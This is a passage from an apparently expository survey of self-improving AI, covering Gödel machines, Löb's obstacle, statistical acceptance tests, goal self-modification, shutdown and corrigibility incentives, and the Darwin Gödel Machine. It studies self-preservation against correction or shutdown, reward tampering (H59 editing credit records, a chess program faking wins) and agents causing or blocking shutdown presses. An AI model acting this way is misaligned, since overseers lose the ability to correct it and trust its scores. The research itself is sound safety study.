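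For decades outsiders could not check any of this against EURISKO's code, and Lenat said he had not kept a copy. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive. White_Flame described the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* and later added that another user, seveno4, had run EURISKO on a modern version of Interlisp with almost no changes. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 published the code with instructions for compiling and starting it, but no results.

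This confirms that a working EURISKO existed, but not that H59 behaved as Lenat described or that the program designed the winning fleets. Lenat ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not match the version he used. Still, somebody could use the files to run an experiment missing from the published record, repeating the same task several times with rule changes switched on and off, and without a person deleting the bad rules each morning.

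## The Gödel machine and the problem of trusting one's own proofs

EURISKO rewrote itself based on its own scores, and Lenat had to lock part of its code and delete bad rules by hand. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program with no locked code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better than carrying on unchanged. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

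### What the machine starts with

The initial software, p, has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any existing learning program and need not be a good one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of p and for proofs that they are worthwhile. Its proofs start from axioms about:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
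- rewards and costs, such as the penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it behaves;
- the initial program p itself;
- the utility function u, for example the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life;
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

Describing p inside p isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

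Only a few fixed instructions can add to a proof, such as one that appends an axiom and one that applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems. As with the kernel of an LCF prover, no sequence of these instructions can insert a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms.

The searcher runs small programs, each of which writes a proof and a proposed rewrite. It gives each program w an initial probability P(w), higher for shorter programs, and works in phases. In phase i it runs every program whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ · P(w) steps. Suppose the language has 16 instructions and the right program is five instructions long, so its probability is about one in a million. If that program needs a million steps, it finishes in phase 40, by which time the search may have used two trillion steps. Schmidhuber proved that the search has the best possible order of growth, because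 the million-fold overhead stays the same as the problems get harder. He expected the machine to reduce such overheads later by rewriting its own searcher.

### The target theorem

Before it can adopt a rewrite, the machine has to prove this statement about some time t in the near future:

u[s(t) ⊕ (switchbit(t) = 1), Env(t)] > u[s(t) ⊕ (switchbit(t) = 0), Env(t)]

Here s(t) is the machine's memory, Env(t) is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means "with this one bit set as shown". If the bit is 1, the machine switches to the rewrite at time t; otherwise p keeps running and searching. The theorem is that switching to this rewrite at time t has higher expected utility than leaving p as it is. Once the machine has proved the theorem, it checks that time t has not yet passed, sets the bit to 1 and runs the rewrite.

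The right-hand side covers everything p might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day. It has found rewrite A, which earns 12 points a day but deletes the searcher. If p would otherwise find rewrite B, worth 15 points a day, on day 20, then waiting is worth

20 · 10 + 80 · 15 = 1,400 points,

against 1,200 for A. The target theorem is false, so a machine with true axioms will not switch. If p would find B only on day 80, waiting is worth 1,100 points and A wins.

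Schmidhuber called such a switch globally optimal because it beats waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce. The claim is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. The new program need not be the best possible one, and in the second case A wins even though B is the better program.

He also argued that this requirement collapses all the meta-levels into one. A proof that a rewrite is useful must already account for every later change the rewrite makes possible, so no further level is needed to supervise those changes. The machine may even delete its proof searcher if the environment rewards only repeating a single action forever, or change its utility function if the change is an improvement under the old one.

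### What the optimality claim assumes

The stated conditions of Schmidhuber's theorem are that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is too weak, because the axioms also have to be true, at least in what they imply about utility. Suppose they include the false statement that a certain memory chip never loses data. This may not contradict any of the other axioms, so the machine could validly prove that it should move its only copy of p to that chip, and then lose p.

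The utility function also has to express what the designers want. In Schmidhuber's design, rewards arrive through inputs that the machine's software cannot overwrite, which would have stopped H59 from editing its score directly. But if the machine can influence whoever sends the rewards, a proof that it can get them without doing the intended work counts as a proof of improvement.

Finally, a proof has to exist and the machine has to find it in time. Schmidhuber acknowledged that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. In an easy case he described, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening and the shops close at 8:30. The agent should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying, without first working out the best route. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) is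 less hopeful about larger changes, because the machine must prove that a rewrite is both beneficial and better than searching further, and the design provides no guidance on which parts of the program to rewrite.

### An attempt to build one

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was working on an implementation of the Gödel machine. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and modify their own code and memory. A program could interrupt itself to do this at about 50 million points per second. A process could easily cripple itself but could not crash the interpreter underneath, so the interpreter acted as a protected core.

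Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a form that a program running on Sleight could reason about, and he listed Löb's theorem among the possible obstacles. Two months later, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* reported that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is:

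if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add not-φ to T and call the result T′.
2. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
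3. If T does not prove φ, adding not-φ to T cannot create a contradiction. T′ can follow this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. This means that T proves φ.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a sufficiently strong reasoner is inconsistent if it proves the statement "if I prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then it is true."

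### Why a successor is hard to approve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what this means for self-modifying programs. Their draft paper, introduced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a tile. They found that the most straightforward way to formalize this runs into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

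Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir. It takes an action a only if it can prove in T that a is safe, meaning that the water will never rise over the wall. It is considering whether to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule but has a much faster prover. It might reason like this:

1. The successor will take action a only if T proves that a is safe.
2. If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
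3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The program can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is □φ → φ, where φ is "a is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The program would therefore have to prove in advance that each action is safe, or show in some other way that the successor won't take it. A program that could do this for every action would have little need for a faster prover.

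The obstacle makes the program too cautious, since it keeps its old code when it can't approve a successor. But giving a program full trust in its own future proofs can make it postpone its goal forever. Suppose its goal is that somebody presses a button on some future day. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that somebody eventually presses the button, so it can safely wait. The next day's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

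### Partial repairs

One repair uses a series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each stronger than the one before. T₁ consists of T₀ plus the assumption, for every φ, that if T₀ proves φ then φ is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁. A program that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the series ends. A designer who starts with T₁₀₀ gets a hundred generations of successors, but each can prove less than its predecessor, so the method is poorly suited to a system that is supposed to improve.

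Another repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The designer adds an unspecified whole number κ and this axiom for every statement φ about κ:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The reservoir program's goal becomes "the water stays below the wall for the next κ days". Suppose the program can prove directly that the water will stay below the wall today, and a successor takes over tomorrow. The successor acts only on a proof that the water will stay low for the κ days starting tomorrow. By the axiom, the first program can conclude that the water will stay low for the first κ − 1 of those days. Adding today makes κ days, so the first program can approve the successor. The successor can approve the next program in the same way.

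This scheme gives a weaker guarantee. The program never proves that the wall is safe forever, or even that κ is greater than zero. People outside the system can see that the guarantee holds for any number they put in place of κ, but the program cannot use their argument. The scheme doesn't work well for goals with no deadline.

*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises these as proofs come in. Even if it now assigns a low probability to a statement φ, its probability for φ, given that it will later put φ above 95%, is at least 0.95. This degree of self-trust is possible because a 95% belief may still be wrong, whereas a theory that assumes everything it proves is true allows for no error.

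This trust has limited precision, because of statements such as "my future probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the statement is false. An inductor given that exact figure would therefore assign the statement a very low probability, not 0.5. Given only that the figure will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and sets no date by which the inductor must be reliable.

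Approving a successor's actions requires a rule for making decisions as well as trust in later beliefs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

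### Proving one rewrite at a time

A machine may not need general trust in T to improve itself if it can compare a particular rewrite with the code it replaces. Schmidhuber noted that to prove the target theorem, the machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value, and that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones.

Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of the problem solver and leaves the proof searcher unchanged. If later rewrites don't depend on what the solver does, the machine will adopt the same ones at the same times with or without this rewrite. Any benefit or harm from them then cancels out of the comparison, and the machine only has to prove that a faster solver earns more reward. Milawa's fidelity claim similarly covers only how a new checker relates to the old one, not whether the old one is right.

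Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, but this is harder than it looks. The faster searcher would find the same rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are beneficial. The machine generally expects them to be beneficial because T will have proved it, which brings back the second step in the reservoir argument. One way to avoid this is to keep the searcher's discoveries on their old schedule and give the saved computing time to the solver. The later rewrites then cancel out again, but the machine gives up the chance to improve itself sooner.

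### Replacing proof with statistics

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, dropped the proof requirement because the necessary model and proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. Their machine compares a proposed version with the current one on sampled tasks and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. This method can test changes to trained models, but it can also accept a useless edit that scored well by luck, an error that proofs avoid.

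Suppose a program proposes 100 edits, all useless, and tests each one independently with a 5% chance of accepting it by mistake. On average it accepts 100 · 0.05 = 5 of them. The chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4%. Each test works as advertised, but the program is almost certain to make a mistake somewhere in the series.

Wu and colleagues set a total error budget, δ, which limits the chance of any false acceptance over the program's whole life. With δ = 0.05 and a known limit of 100 edits, each test could use a false-acceptance rate of 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it cannot exceed 5%. This bound holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters because each accepted edit affects what the program proposes next.

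If nobody knows how many edits there will be, the k-th test can use

α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)].

For δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. The total never exceeds 0.05, however many tests there are. Rejected edits use up their share too. Otherwise, a program could restart the count after every failure and test edits at the most lenient level until one passed.

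The guarantee requires each test to stay within its allowed error rate, given everything that happened before it. The program must therefore commit to the candidate, the scoring rule and the allowed error rate before it reads the confirmation results. It can use other data to find promising candidates, but it must not count those results as confirmation.

In one suitable test, the program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each comparison that the new version will do better than the old one. If the edit is no improvement, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 2,000 units is at most 1 in 2,000. A program with an allowance of 0.0005 can accept the edit as soon as the money reaches 2,000. Unlike many standard tests, this one lets the program check after every comparison without raising the error rate.

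Wu and colleagues also reintroduce a protected core. Candidate changes cannot rewrite the evaluator, the test or the record of the budget, or bypass the rules for accessing confirmation data. Changing any of these requires a separate argument that the new arrangement is valid. The machine therefore cannot freely rewrite its own verifier, an ability central to Schmidhuber's proposal.

### What the error budget costs

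A stricter test needs more evidence to recognize a real improvement. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that one simple test accepts an improvement of size μ with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons n satisfies

n > (2 / μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Suppose an edit raises the score by 0.02 and the designer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. At α = 0.05, about 53,000 comparisons are enough. Under the schedule above, the formula gives about 92,000 for the tenth test and about 126,000 for the hundredth. Better tests may need fewer. The size of the gain matters more than the significance level, because halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

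The experiments show why a lower error rate is not always worth the extra comparisons. In one, the program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals, over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. When it adopted any setting that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each setting separately at 5% did just as well with less effort, so the gain came from careful testing and not from the shared budget.

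In simulations with a mix of good, useless and harmful edits, the shared budget reduced the share of runs containing a non-improving change from between 3.35% and 3.95% with separate tests to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But at least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were edits with no effect. The budget also blocked some useful edits, and final scores were lower.

Wu and colleagues then tried the method on an image classifier. The program accepted a new version that was 11.9 percentage points more accurate in 25,000 confirmation comparisons. It rejected the next candidate, which had gained 0.4 points on the development images but did no better than its parent in confirmation. The experiment was only one run with two decisions. In a later revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues stopped counting several of their earlier learning results as certified improvements because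 the statistical bounds did not support that claim.

The budget can also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each fresh test has a fixed limit, the expected number of acceptances over an endless series is finite. The allowances eventually become too small for even excellent evidence to meet.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider limiting the chance of even one mistake too conservative. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause a larger loss than the designer has chosen to tolerate.

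As a program accepts more changes, TRUST can use more lenient tests. Suppose 0.04 of the error budget remains and the program uses a tenth of it, 0.004, on the next test. If the program has accepted no changes, the test's error allowance is 0.004. If it has accepted nine, the allowance is 0.04, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of the accepted changes.

The more lenient rule, which limits the expected share of bad changes, helps only when the program finds some good edits. In the example of the 100 useless edits, if the designer tolerates no loss and also counts useless edits as bad, every acceptance is a mistake, so the share of bad changes is 100% whenever the program accepts anything. Limiting the expected share to 5% then also limits the chance of any acceptance to 5%.

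Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on question-answering and coding tasks, using agents built around two language models. The agents rewrote their own prompts, tools and other components, while the models stayed fixed. When an agent kept every change that scored higher on a sample, an average of 45.59% of the changes it accepted were actually worse. With TRUST the figure was 2.78%, and final scores were higher than with the other statistical methods they tried.

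A language model also helped allocate the error budget among candidates. It chose each candidate's share before seeing that candidate's test results, and fixed rules kept the total within the budget. Bad choices could therefore waste opportunities but could not invalidate the guarantee, much as a faulty tactic cannot create a false theorem in an LCF prover.

TRUST's weaker point is that it reuses validation tasks. After several rounds, an agent may have adapted to those particular tasks, which makes its later changes look better than they are. To correct for this, TRUST calculates the probability that the next task has already been used before drawing it. The higher this probability, the better the new version's result has to be to count in its favour, even if the task turns out to be new. But the designer has to choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee no longer holds if the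 real bias is larger. Limiting the share of bad changes is also unsuitable where a single one could be disastrous. If an agent made 99 small improvements and one change that deleted its users' files, only 1% of its changes would be bad.

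## Formal models of agents that can change their goals or policy

TRUST and the other statistical tests evaluate each change with a scoring rule that the agent can't edit. An agent that could edit any part of itself might also rewrite its goal, and it would then no longer choose its actions by the old scoring rule. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether such an agent would leave its goal alone depends on how it values its own future.

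### Changing the policy and changing the goal

In this model, the agent acts and receives an observation at each time step. Its policy is the rule that picks an action from the history so far. Its utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes a discounted sum of these scores. The score at step t has γ^(t−1) times the weight of the score at the first step, where γ is between 0 and 1.

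Self-modification adds a second half to every action:

- In policy self-modification, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step.
- In utility self-modification, it chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It then follows a policy that is optimal for the new function.

The first half belongs to the object level and the second half to the meta level. The modelled agent is more powerful than a real one would be, since it can modify itself at any step and knows what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues also assume "modification independence", meaning that neither the observations nor the scores depend on the modifications, so a modification matters only through what the agent does afterwards.

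### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes it will go on following its present policy, even if it changes that policy.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self will behave.

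Suppose an agent can do a task tomorrow that is worth 5 by its present goal, which gives idleness 0. Tonight it can rewrite the goal so that idleness scores 100, in which case it will spend tomorrow idle. (Dividing every score by 100 fits the example to the model's scale without affecting any choice.)

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 100 | Rewrites it |
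| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent expects to do the task whether or not it rewrites the goal. If it breaks this tie at random, it earns 2.5 on average by the original goal. If the rewrite also freed some memory worth 0.1, the agent would always choose it, because it would expect 5.1 instead of 5. Modification independence rules out such side benefits, but real edits may well have them.

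Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that gives everything the maximum score is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent among self-modifications if its policies don't take past modifications into account, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies whose actions are just as good by the original utility function. This result covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy may still contain terrible instructions for what to do after an action the agent would never take.

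Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that he showed only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is true even of ignorant agents. They showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense. The Gödel machine is also realistic, since it judges each rewrite by its current utility function.

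The guarantee protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that it could use to set its utility to the maximum. A realistic version would not do this, because it would play worse chess afterwards. But it might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it received rewards for games it hadn't won. H59 exploited a similar gap when it edited EURISKO's records of who had discovered what.

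### Small mistakes that grow

The result for realistic agents assumes that they choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose initial choice may fall short of the best possible expected value by up to ε. They proved that by step t, self-modification can cost it, on average, at most

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

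The second term is the most that any agent can earn. The first grows exponentially because discounting makes a distant loss look small today. Suppose a task worth 5 is sixteen steps away and γ is 0.9. The task is worth only 5 · 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93 today, so an agent that makes errors of up to 1 could rewrite its goal now and lose all 5 points when the time comes.

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 on the model's scale. Its possible loss rises to about 0.1 after 22 steps, to 1 after 44, and to the full 10 after 66. With γ = 0.5, an agent can lose everything after eight steps, so shortsighted agents may deteriorate faster. An equally imperfect agent that can't modify itself stays within 0.01 of the best choice throughout. Tětek and colleagues constructed agents that lose nearly as much as the formula allows.

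Because the limit applies to the average loss, it can allow a rare disaster. With the same numbers, the agent could adopt a policy that fails completely after an observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. The failure would lose 9 points, but the expected loss would be only 0.009, which is within the permitted error.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous here than imperfect choice. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent won't adopt a policy that looks worse according to its nearly correct knowledge.

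These are worst cases for agents with unlimited power to modify themselves and nobody to correct them. If the designers care only about the discounted total, the agent never loses more than ε. But designers often discount the future because long-term planning takes too much computation, and then they still care about the later losses.

### Edits that undermine learning

An agent can also increase its utility while becoming less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension. In one example, a program labels numbers as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility.

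Suppose a program fits a polynomial to ten labelled numbers and can change the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten different numbers, even random ones, so a perfect score doesn't show that it will predict the label of an eleventh. Raising the degree never makes the best fit to the ten numbers worse, so a program whose utility depends on fit, with a bonus for flexibility, would keep raising the degree.

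The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent's edits preserve learning guarantees that hold for any distribution of data if and only if the set of all predictors the agent could reach through those edits has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. A family with a single predictor has no flexibility, but 1,024 such families can together produce every labelling of ten points.

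One proposed rule requires each edit to pass two gates. The edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least a set margin τ plus an allowance for sampling error, and the new predictors must belong to a limited set fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the program starts at 30% error, the best permitted predictor has 10% error, and τ is 2 percentage points, the program can accept at most ten edits.

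The gates need protection too, since an agent might raise its utility by weakening them. Wang and colleagues suggest locking the gates or requiring that every edit to them preserve the limit, but they do not claim to have solved the regress. They also concede that large neural networks often learn well even when worst-case theory offers no useful guarantee, so an agent that breaks their condition loses the guarantee but won't necessarily fail. It is also hard to calculate a reliable limit for an agent that changes its prompts, tools and memory at the same time.

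*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to correction. Human feedback is also a learning signal, so an agent that has become too flexible for the amount of data it has may fail to learn the right lesson from feedback, even if the agent has no reason to resist it.

### Why a protected goal resists correction

A realistic agent has a reason to resist changes to its goal. Suppose its designers discover that a task worth 5 by its current goal is harmful, and they want to give it a different goal. With the new goal, it would do something worth 0 by its current one, so it would give up anything less than 5 points to stop them. The agent would resist this necessary change for the same reason it would resist a foolish one.

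Everitt and colleagues modeled only changes that an agent makes to itself, but they expected a realistic agent to resist its designers' changes as well. They also warned that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually might prevent further changes to the version it has learned so far, and that an agent meant to explore might turn exploration off.

Researchers disagree about how far this worry extends. Thorstad (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, which could outweigh self-preservation. Arguments that agents would resist shutdown even in a catastrophe therefore need further assumptions about the agents' goals and their relative weights. Hudson (*Corrigibility Transformation*, 2025) cites growing evidence that language models sometimes act to avoid being changed, while Thorstad considers the evidence on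 shutdown too limited for strong conclusions.

Thorstad is right that the 5-against-0 comparison depends on a goal that gives no value to being corrected. But writing a goal that gives correction the right value is surprisingly hard.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this problem using an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function under which the agent would:

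1. shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. not prevent anybody from pressing it;
3. not cause anybody to press it;
4. build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Suppose an agent expects a value of 5 from continuing to run, and its designers add a reward for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is 3, the agent has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button. If the reward is 8, it has an incentive to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 5 removes both incentives, but only while the expected value of continuing stays at 5.

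Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the reward to keep the two sides equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the adjustment after an action a is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where U_N is the ordinary utility function, U_S is the one that rewards shutdown, and E is the expected value. The agent will shut down when told to, and won't pay anything to make a press more or less likely. But it violates the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the button takes a little extra effort. The adjustment cancels any penalty for machines that keep running, so the agent won't make even that effort.

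In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press becomes 10. The adjustment makes being shut down worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. In a more serious case, the agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after every disappointing result.

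Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the coin problem, but they expected the problem with the machines to be harder to fix. Armstrong's version avoids the problem with the machines but still makes the agent take bad gambles.

### Uncertainty, safety layers and a different score

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead models an agent that is unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth 10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the user always decides correctly whether to switch the robot off, and 3 if the user is wrong 30% of the time. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would expect the user to switch it off only by mistake, so it would prefer to act. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model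 where the robot learns from a person's signals. If the person is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch.

This approach assumes the robot is already trying to find out what people want and has a sound method for doing so. Soares and colleagues described an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

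Other designers add protection around an existing goal. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) proved that a safety layer can stop an agent from resisting changes to its goal and give it a reason to protect the layer. The proof covers only "non-hostile" universes, in which no outside force is strong enough to break the layer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety values from the task reward and limits the chance that the agent, or any agent it creates, will violate them. Designers still have to train measures of those values, and these measures can be inaccurate.

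Hudson's method changes how the agent scores its actions. Suppose the direct route to a target is worth 5, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 4. Half the time, somebody will send the signal on the direct route, so taking that route and obeying is worth 2.5 on average. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent takes the detour. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse without penalty, but scores every action as if it had refused and adds a small bonus, such as 0.1, for accepting shutdown. The direct route with acceptance now scores 5.1 and the detour at most 4.1. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses, so there is no later reward that it could gain by avoiding shutdown.

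Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem tend to reduce performance a great deal, but Hudson proves that this one doesn't reduce it before an update arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that disabling the signal has at least a slight downside for the agent. The basic version doesn't make the agent build successors that accept updates, though Hudson describes an extension that does. The scores also depend on the agent's predictions. If it underestimates the direct route's value by more than 1 point, it will take the detour and disable the signal.

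## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, which test changes by experiment

Hudson's method only works if the agent predicts the results of its actions fairly well. A program that edits its own source code can rarely do this, because a testing tool that helps an agent in one setting may confuse it in another. The program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a change, runs the changed version on test problems and records the score, so it needs neither predictions nor proofs. The name combines Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with Darwin's theory because variation and selection replace the proofs.

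### A coding agent that edits its own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold (also called a harness, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. The first scaffold is deliberately plain, with one prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. The scaffold is written in Python, and the agent can edit all of it.

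Each round has five steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of an attempt at a test problem, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM runs the child on test problems.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

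A child can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. High-scoring agents and agents with few children are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance. In the main run, the best agent's line of descent included two children, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A program that kept only the best version would have dropped that line.

To save money, the DGM tests child agents in stages. Each child first gets 10 problems, and gets 50 more only if it shows it can edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 problems and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.

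The agent can't change the archive, the choice of parents, the tests or step 2, which uses a prompt that people wrote. The prompt contains the agent's code, the log, the problem, the agent's attempted solution, the hidden tests and their results. It calls for one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability, written so that a software engineer could implement it. Without the word "general", the plan could be to copy the answer to a known test into the agent's code. After 80 rounds the agent may have little of its original scaffold left, but the same prompt still determines what kind of improvement it attempts.

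### The coding results

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. The first and last scaffolds can still be compared, because both used the same model.

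A human engineer might have made most of the improvements. The evolved editing tool could show part of a file and replace a single passage. The agent began to make several attempts at a problem and use another model call to choose the best. The gains also carried over to models not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scaffold solved 19.0% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The gains transferred less reliably between benchmarks. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the Polyglot score, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

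Two further runs each left out one part of the design. In one, the first agent made all the edits, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the DGM kept only the latest working version, and one bad edit made every later improvement harder. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) points out that 51.3% of the new agents in the full DGM could still edit code, against 32.5% in each of the reduced versions. About half of the full DGM's new agents were therefore no use for further self-modification, but it could discard them with little computation because the failure showed up in the first ten problems.

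Less obvious errors are harder to filter out, because chance affects every score. Suppose 20 agents each have a 40% chance of solving any problem. On 60 problems, the best of them will score about 52% on average, purely by luck. If the DGM then tests that agent on 140 new problems and combines the results, the expected score falls to

(60 · 0.52 + 140 · 0.40) / 200 ≈ 0.44,

which is closer to the truth but still too high. Something like this may have happened on Polyglot. The best agent solved 38.0% of the problems used during the run but 30.7% of the full benchmark, whereas the first agent scored about 14% on both. The DGM has no error budget like the one Wu and colleagues added to their machine, so nothing limits how many lucky edits it builds on.

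### A perfect score without a solution

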